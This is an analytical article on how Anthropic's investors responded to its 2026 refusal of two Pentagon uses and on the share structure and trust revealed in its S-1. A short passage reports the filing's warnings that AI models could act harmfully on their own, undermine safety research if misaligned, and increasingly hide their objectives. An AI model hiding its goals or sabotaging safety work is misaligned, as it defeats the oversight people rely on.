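So the later investors did expect, when they invested, that OpenAI would drop one of its limits, the cap on their returns. The first investors benefited too. Khosla's hundredfold cap disappeared because investors who arrived five or six years after him had insisted on removing it, and he gained whether or not he had expected the change.

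## Did Anthropic's investors support its safety limits when these threatened revenue?

The investors who funded OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 wanted to remove a limit on their own returns. Early in 2026, Anthropic's investors faced a different kind of limit. The company's restrictions on how the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could use its product threatened to cost them money through lost sales.

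### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human deciding to fire. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department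 switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Federal law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage or spying. Microsoft (2026) pointed out in a court brief that the government had never publicly done this to an American company.

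Hegseth also went well beyond what the law allows by declaring that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* noted that this would have stopped Nvidia, which supplies the US military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

### How much money was at risk

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mathews gives its reported value as $200 million, or roughly 1 per cent of annual revenue, but that was the maximum over two years. At $100 million a year, the contract was worth about half a per cent of the $19 billion in annualised revenue that a source gave in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

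Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the court much larger figures. He estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers thought the ban covered only their Pentagon work. The company could lose several billion if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would lose them government business. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

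Rao had a reason to stress the worst case, since a company asking for an urgent court order must show serious harm. But he made the declaration under oath and gave the lower figure as well as the higher one.

He also told the court why people invest in Anthropic. In extracts printed in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, he says they supply capital "because they believe Anthropic's models will remain at or near the frontier" and does not mention safety. He was explaining why a loss of confidence would be dangerous, not listing every motive, but his account differs from that of several venture firms, which had written that trust was the company's main advantage.

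According to Rao, a major investor had also told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. The investor therefore had to worry about its other holdings as well as its Anthropic shares.

### Three reports on the investors

On 4 and 5 March, before any court had ruled, Reuters, Fortune and Semafor each reported on how investors were reacting.

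Reuters cited seven unnamed people, at least some of them investors. They said investors had restated their support for Anthropic in talks with its executives and had asked for a settlement with the Pentagon. The talks focused on avoiding a ban that would cover all Pentagon contractors. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had spoken to Amodei, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with the company. Some investors were asking contacts in the Trump administration to calm things down. Each of these last details came from only two people.

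Some investors told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," said one person briefed on the matter. Others thought he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers his stand had attracted.

Mathews spoke to six investors in Anthropic for Fortune and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but said America's adversaries were pursuing both with far fewer constraints. He was also disappointed that the two sides were arguing about national security in public. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for Anthropic. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published an essay in Italian supporting Amodei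 and calling his argument about weapons, "on the surface, unimpeachable".

*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026, *Semafor*) reported that the company's most prominent backers had said nothing in public. When Anthropic came up in a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people who had heard about it. One investor told Albergotti that speaking out might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked investors to keep quiet.

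This evidence doesn't fully support the headline. An investor who stays silent at the company's request is cooperating with it. Jassy's conduct is also hard to interpret. Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon wanted it to survive, but Amazon also sells to the government and had its own reasons not to offend Hegseth. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern about such designations, but the letter didn't name Anthropic.

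### Objecting to the limit or to the tactics

Saying that an investor "supported" or "criticised" Anthropic can leave unclear what the investor thought of the two limits. Investors could have held at least three positions, which lead to different advice.

| Position | What the investor would have advised in March 2026 | What the investor would advise if the limit lost more money than it brought in |
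|---|---|---|
| Opposes the limit | Accept "all lawful uses" | Accept "all lawful uses" |
| Supports the limit but dislikes the tactics | Refuse quietly and keep negotiating | Keep the limit |
| Supports the limit because it helps the brand | Refuse in public | Drop the limit |

Tohme probably held the first position, though his brief comment could also refer to how Anthropic behaved. The person who complained of ego and diplomacy was criticising tactics, and nothing in the quotation suggests that they wanted Claude to control weapons. Russell mixed the two objections. The investors who said that Amodei would lose staff and customers by giving in were making a commercial argument, which would no longer hold if the staff and customers stopped caring.

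Of the investors quoted in the three articles, only Hable answered the question in the table's last column. He said Amodei had done the right thing "even if that would be a net negative".

The investors in the Reuters article asked for a "solution", which fits all three positions because it depends on what the settlement would say. On 27 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said it also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". An investor who wanted the dispute to end might have been happy with similar wording for Anthropic, even if Amodei was right that it would have protected very little. Reuters does not report whether anyone suggested this.

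On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying the military with its models at nominal cost, but he did not give up either limit. An investor who disliked only the tactics would have wanted this, although the timing alone does not show that investors persuaded him.

### Would a quieter refusal have cost less?

The investors who blamed Amodei's manner assumed that the government was punishing Anthropic for how it refused. Two federal courts have since examined the government's reasons, and their rulings support different conclusions.

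Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. By then, the government's lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing on the case.

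On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years while the department praised its work and gave it a high security clearance. The private negotiations had stayed respectful. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

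If Lin is right, the critics of Amodei's tactics had a point. He was entitled to speak publicly, but if he had refused in private, Anthropic might have lost only one contract. Defence officials similarly told Axios they thought he should have walked away more quietly. But Hegseth first threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, although by then Amodei had written and given an interview about the same issues, and newspapers were covering the negotiations.

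The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking to the press. The government fared better in an appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic had challenged a second designation that Hegseth made under a different law. On 25 September the judges upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough reason to think that relying on Claude endangered national security (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

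If the department feared a supplier that set conditions on military use, better diplomacy would not have helped. An investor who wanted the ban lifted would then have had to ask Anthropic to drop the limits, and could not have blamed the ban on Amodei's personality.

The rulings left Anthropic with a smaller loss than it had feared in March. Lin struck down the order to cut all commercial ties, but the appeals court let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Rao had estimated that a narrow ban similar to this one would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then the company had listed the dispute among the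 risks in its share filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

### How far a few interviews can go

Mathews interviewed six of the smaller holders on Anthropic's share register, or roughly 2 per cent of the 270 or so she estimates there are. If she had picked the six at random and two had objected to the limits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such holders who objected would run from about 4 to 78 per cent, so the interviews would rule out very little.

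She also could not pick the six at random, because she needed people willing to talk to a reporter in the middle of a crisis. Some held their stakes through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist to own shares in one business on behalf of several people. The vehicle is then the registered shareholder, so some of the six may not have been among the 270.

Readers also can't tell whether an unnamed source owns 1% of Anthropic or a tiny share of an investment vehicle that holds its stock, or whether the same person spoke to both Reuters and Semafor. None of the three articles identifies a source as a backer from Anthropic's first three funding rounds. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Spark Capital, whose views would be the best evidence of what the early backers had agreed to, do not appear in them.

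Counting how many investors were supportive would mislead even with a better sample, because a few have far more influence than the rest. Rao told the court that no frontier AI company could yet pay for its own infrastructure. Anyone who could supply the next several billion dollars, or the chips to spend it on, therefore had informal control that Tohme and Hable lacked. Amazon and Google were among the investors who could, and in March both were still offering Claude to customers outside defence. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reported that they said so only through spokespeople. Continuing to sell Claude was a form of support, but it also earned money and didn't require either company to have an opinion about autonomous weapons.

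Microsoft went further in its brief of 10 March, which it filed as Anthropic's business partner and a major military contractor. It told the court that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, which matches one of Anthropic's limits. It was more cautious about weapons, and opposed putting the country in a position where autonomous machines "could independently start a war". That would still permit an autonomous weapon in a war that people had started, which Anthropic's policy did not. Most of the brief concerns the cost to Microsoft and other contractors of removing Claude from their products at short notice, and Microsoft asked for a pause so the two sides could negotiate.

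Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several other investors also defended Anthropic's right to set its own terms by joining a brief to the appeals court in Washington. Chambers describes them as "values-led investors" who argued that the government was threatening anyone who invests in companies for their principles. They are not known to own Anthropic shares, so they may have had nothing to lose if the company's sales fell.

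### What investors did with their money

Axios counted more than 200 venture investors who had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in February 2026. Newspapers had reported on the Pentagon negotiations since January, so the February investors could have known about the disagreement when they invested. They could hardly have predicted that the government would respond by trying to cut the company off from every military contractor.

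Later investors knew what had happened. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, and it heard the case on 19 May. Anthropic raised another $65 billion that month. It listed on the stock market in November, while the September ruling against it still stood. No investor is publicly known to have sold shares or withheld money because of the two limits. One of the six people in the Fortune article had recently sold shares, but Mathews does not say why.

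The lack of known departures is limited evidence that investors supported the limits. Shareholders in a private company can usually sell without announcing it, and a fund that declines to join a funding round seldom says why publicly. An investor who disliked the limits might also have stayed because the shares were rising so fast. Sidhu writes in the newspaper column *Anthropic’s Astonishing Rise and Its Reckoning with the American War Machine* that nearly half of the $62.6 billion profit that Google's parent, Alphabet, made in one quarter came from the increased value of its Anthropic shares. If that is right, Alphabet gained about $30 billion on paper in three months, about 300 times the annual value of the Pentagon contract. A shareholder with gains that large has little reason to quarrel over the contract, whatever it thinks of the limits.

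Annualised revenue also grew quickly, from about $19 billion in early March to $47 billion in May. Rao's warning may still have been right, because he was describing what might happen if the government's measures remained in force, and Lin blocked most of them within a month. The stand may not have caused the growth, since annualised revenue had already risen by $5 billion in the few weeks before the Reuters article.

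### A stand that customers liked

By the time investors gave their opinions, refusing the Pentagon had made Anthropic popular. Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic said that more people signed up on Monday 2 March than on any previous day. Supporters chalked messages of thanks outside its offices. An investor who cared only about money could have concluded from this that Amodei should hold firm.

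The download charts made the commercial case look stronger than it was. The new users were mostly consumers, but about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers, whom the government was frightening. The other 20 per cent came to about $3.8 billion a year. If the designation had cost Anthropic $2 billion in business sales, its non-business revenue would have had to grow by more than half to make up the loss.

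In the first week of March, investors faced a real possibility of a large loss, and nobody knew what the courts would do. Opinions from that week are better evidence of their priorities than later investments, made after the danger had shrunk. None of the three articles reports an investor telling Amodei to give up the limits, though Tohme and Russell came close to it in public. But giving up the limits might also have driven away staff and customers, so an investor could have wanted Amodei to keep them for financial reasons alone.

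A harder test of investors' support would be a limit that nobody outside the company admires or even notices, such as holding back a profitable model because of a danger that only its researchers can see. The Pentagon dispute offers very little evidence of what investors would do in that case. Hable said Amodei would have been right even if the result were a net loss. That is the clearest statement by a named investor that he would accept a loss, but he was predicting a gain when he made it.

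## What are buyers of public shares asked to accept?

During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's investors knew more about its governance than the public did because they had signed agreements that nobody else could read. This was still true in early October 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter who chose the directors. But the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that might have limited whom the trustees could elect. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque, in an article that Bilanz ran in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

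Four days later Anthropic filed a registration statement, or S-1, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its 33 exhibits include the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anyone thinking of buying a share could now read the kind of documents that early backers had accepted in private.

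Anthropic blacked out parts of its commercial contracts, which the rules permit when the terms are confidential and the company considers them immaterial. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic withheld the targets. Buyers can study in detail how the company is formally controlled, but they can't see some of the terms that give suppliers informal control.

### Who elects whom

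After the listing, Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
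| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust has no say in this vote, but it chooses the other four directors without the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's power and the founders' 50.1 per cent should not be added together, because they are not parts of the same vote.

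The founders' percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. But Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say in the controlling vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

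A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven founders voting yes or no, one side always has at least four, so this rule matters only if somebody abstains or leaves. If six remain and split three against three, and 70 per cent of Class A votes are in favour, then 70 per cent of the Class F votes also count in favour, so the Class A holders in effect decide the question. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

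Buyers in the offering received very few votes. At $83 a share, Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion implies roughly 18 billion shares, of which the public bought 1.127 billion, or 6 per cent. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, which leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares. The new buyers hold about 9 per cent of those, which gives them roughly 5 per cent of the general vote. The founders hold about 240 million Class A shares each, and together they have about 50 per cent more shares than the public bought in the offering.

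Early backers also gave up their right to elect a director. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Shareholders now fill the three seats outside the trust's control by general vote, so the founders can choose all three directors.

The trust's majority was also weaker in October than it appears in the table. Jay Kreps, the first director it chose, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. Until they did, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter that loops examined, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

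Because the trust chooses most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating committee, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Trustees choose their own successors, but Zinner notes that they must notify that committee in advance. Amodei therefore learns beforehand who will help choose the directors supervising her, though she has no veto over the trustees' choices.

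### Who could weaken the trust?

In the 2023 design, as Morley and colleagues described it, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could, without the trustees' consent, make changes such as reducing the number of directors the trust elects from four to two. By September 2026 the charter contained no such override, according to loops. It allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any provision for bypassing the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was then still private.

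Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, each group's power depends on whether the trustees agree to the change.

| Group | If the trustees agree | If the trustees object |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Have already consented | Cannot stop founders and employees who act together |
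| Founders | Can block it in the general vote | Can block it, but need the employees to pass it |
| Employees | May have a vote, if the change is among their limited matters | Can block it by refusing to join the founders |
| Public shareholders | Cannot block it while the founders vote together | Cannot block it |
| Amazon and Google | Cannot block it with their shares, unless the law gives their class a vote | The same |

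Even an agreed change would need the board's approval, since Delaware law requires directors to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Four directors loyal to the trust could block it. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure is "wickedly tricky" because so many parties have to agree.

No outside investor can remove the trust's powers, however many shares they buy. The founders and employees would find it much easier, because they work together and most of them own stock whose value could fall if the trustees intervened. The trust is therefore a strong check on outside shareholders but a weaker one on the founders, who need only persuade their staff to agree.

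OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal role through their Class E stock, which they lose, along with the vote, if they go to work for a competitor. A formal role might make a dispute more orderly, but employees could still threaten to leave, and Anthropic would still need them.

Once the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will have the whole general vote. Directors will serve staggered three-year terms, however, so shareholders will not be able to replace all of them in a single year. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

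The trust's membership supports his point. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at the time of the filing were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Of these, AI safety is the least evident in the four trustees' careers. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who had worked on AI safety for years, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

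### The warnings

Anthropic warned that holders of its public shares will usually be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". On the cover page, it called its governance "novel" and said that directors must balance stockholders' "pecuniary interests" against the interests of people the company affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity".

Buyers therefore cannot count on the board to put either their returns or safety first. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the filing that explicitly requires the board to make decisions about releasing a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell,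 a former White House official. OpenAI's memorandum with California, by contrast, lets a named committee halt a release. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly complained in Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*).

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some people "within our organization" share this concern. Autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic's own models now do a growing share of its safety research, and could undermine that work if they were misaligned. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability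 to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophe. For someone who cares only about money, this matters more than the warning about human extinction. Suppose that, if no catastrophe happens, Anthropic's shares will multiply the buyer's money by *a* and an index fund will multiply it by *b*. If there is a probability *p* that AI destroys humanity, the buyer compares

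(1 − *p*) × *a* with (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The same factor appears on both sides, so the buyer should prefer Anthropic whenever *a* is larger than *b*, whatever the value of *p*. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. A buyer could believe him and still find no financial reason to choose a different share. But if there is a probability *q* of a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic and leaves the rest of the economy intact, the comparison becomes

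(1 − *q*) × *a* with *b*.

At *q* = 10 per cent, Anthropic shares have to offer 11 per cent more than the index fund to be worth buying, and at 25 per cent they have to offer a third more. A risk warning is usually meant to let buyers demand a lower price for a riskier share. A warning about extinction can't do this, because no price would compensate buyers for extinction, but it might still persuade someone, for moral reasons, not to buy.

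The political warnings are ordinary risk disclosures. Anthropic said that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalization and Amodei's reputation among the risks. So buyers of public shares could see in advance that a safety limit might cost them money, while the investors caught up in the March dispute learned this as it happened.

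### Can buyers later claim surprise?

On one view, buyers of Anthropic's public shares can't fairly complain about the founders' control, because the company told them before they bought that their votes would not matter, that profit would compete with the mission and that its product might cause a catastrophe. Carly Page of The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), wrote that Wall Street was being asked to pay for Anthropic's ambitions but "not necessarily to call the shots".

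Mowshowitz thinks the filing is less frank than this. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats aligning AI mostly as a routine problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". He says it plays down both the danger and its "willingness to pay real costs for safety".

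Nolan had nearly the opposite reaction, calling the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company going public had made. The two were using different standards. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with a chief executive's talk of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of doom. Mowshowitz's criticism also fits some passages better than others. The warning that the company may become worse at detecting misaligned models, for example, is not a routine disclosure.

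Anthropic's lawyers would want to list every danger, since buyers can sue over a misleading omission in a registration statement, but the people selling the shares would want to avoid frightening buyers. A long list of risks in bland language would satisfy both groups, and Mowshowitz describes something close to that.

Mowshowitz's point about costs matters more to buyers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with doing things he values "including at substantial cost", although he still considers its safety culture inadequate. If Anthropic is more willing to give up profit than its filing suggests, buyers have overestimated their likely returns. A decision to withhold a valuable model could then surprise them, even though the cover page stated the directors' duty to balance. The filing may instead be accurate, and Anthropic may have become less willing to make sacrifices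 than its admirers believe. Mowshowitz's reading of the tone can't settle which is true, because Anthropic has not yet faced such a decision as a listed company.

Disclosure proves that buyers had access to the terms, but they may not have read or understood them. American law mostly doesn't require them to do either, since a buyer can usually sue over a false registration statement without having read it. An index fund buys a share because it is in the index. Someone who did read the filing would still need to work out how the share classes, the trust agreement and the rules on vacancies interact to see that founders and employees might overrule the trustees, or that the trust could lose its majority because of one empty seat.

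Disclosure also doesn't show whether buyers expect the limits to hold. Two people might place the same order at the same price, one because the trust reassures them and the other because they expect the founders to keep it from acting.

### What the buyers paid

The shares sold successfully despite the founders' control. On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83, above its proposed range (Anthropic, 2026; Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading began the next day. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the banks had also exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of these shares, worth about $2 billion.

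Buyers have said little in public about the structure, so the main evidence of how they judged it is the share price, which is hard to interpret. If they saw a 10 per cent chance that the trustees or founders would make a decision that halved the company's value, they should have paid 5 per cent less than for an otherwise identical company without that risk. But no such company exists for comparison, and a 5 per cent discount could not be distinguished from price movements as large as those in the first two days of trading, when the share closed at $88.91, 7 per cent above the offer price, on the second day.

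Many buyers were also used to having little control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance scholar Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't mean that weak shareholders make companies perform better, because founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping the votes. But an investor who knew the figures would have had little reason to turn down Anthropic because of the founders' share alone. The trust is different, since hardly any of those companies let people with no financial stake choose most of the board.

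Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock, all non-voting Class N, in a private sale alongside the offering. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. He adds that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

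Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects a public listing to increase the pressure on Anthropic's governance. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would reduce the wealth of the employees whose support the founders would need to overrule the trust.

OpenAI does not appear to have filed a public registration statement by early December 2026, so people who want to know its terms still rely on court exhibits, its agreement with California and press reports. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. If OpenAI listed under its present structure, its nonprofit would appoint every director, and buyers of its shares would have no vote on who sat on the board.
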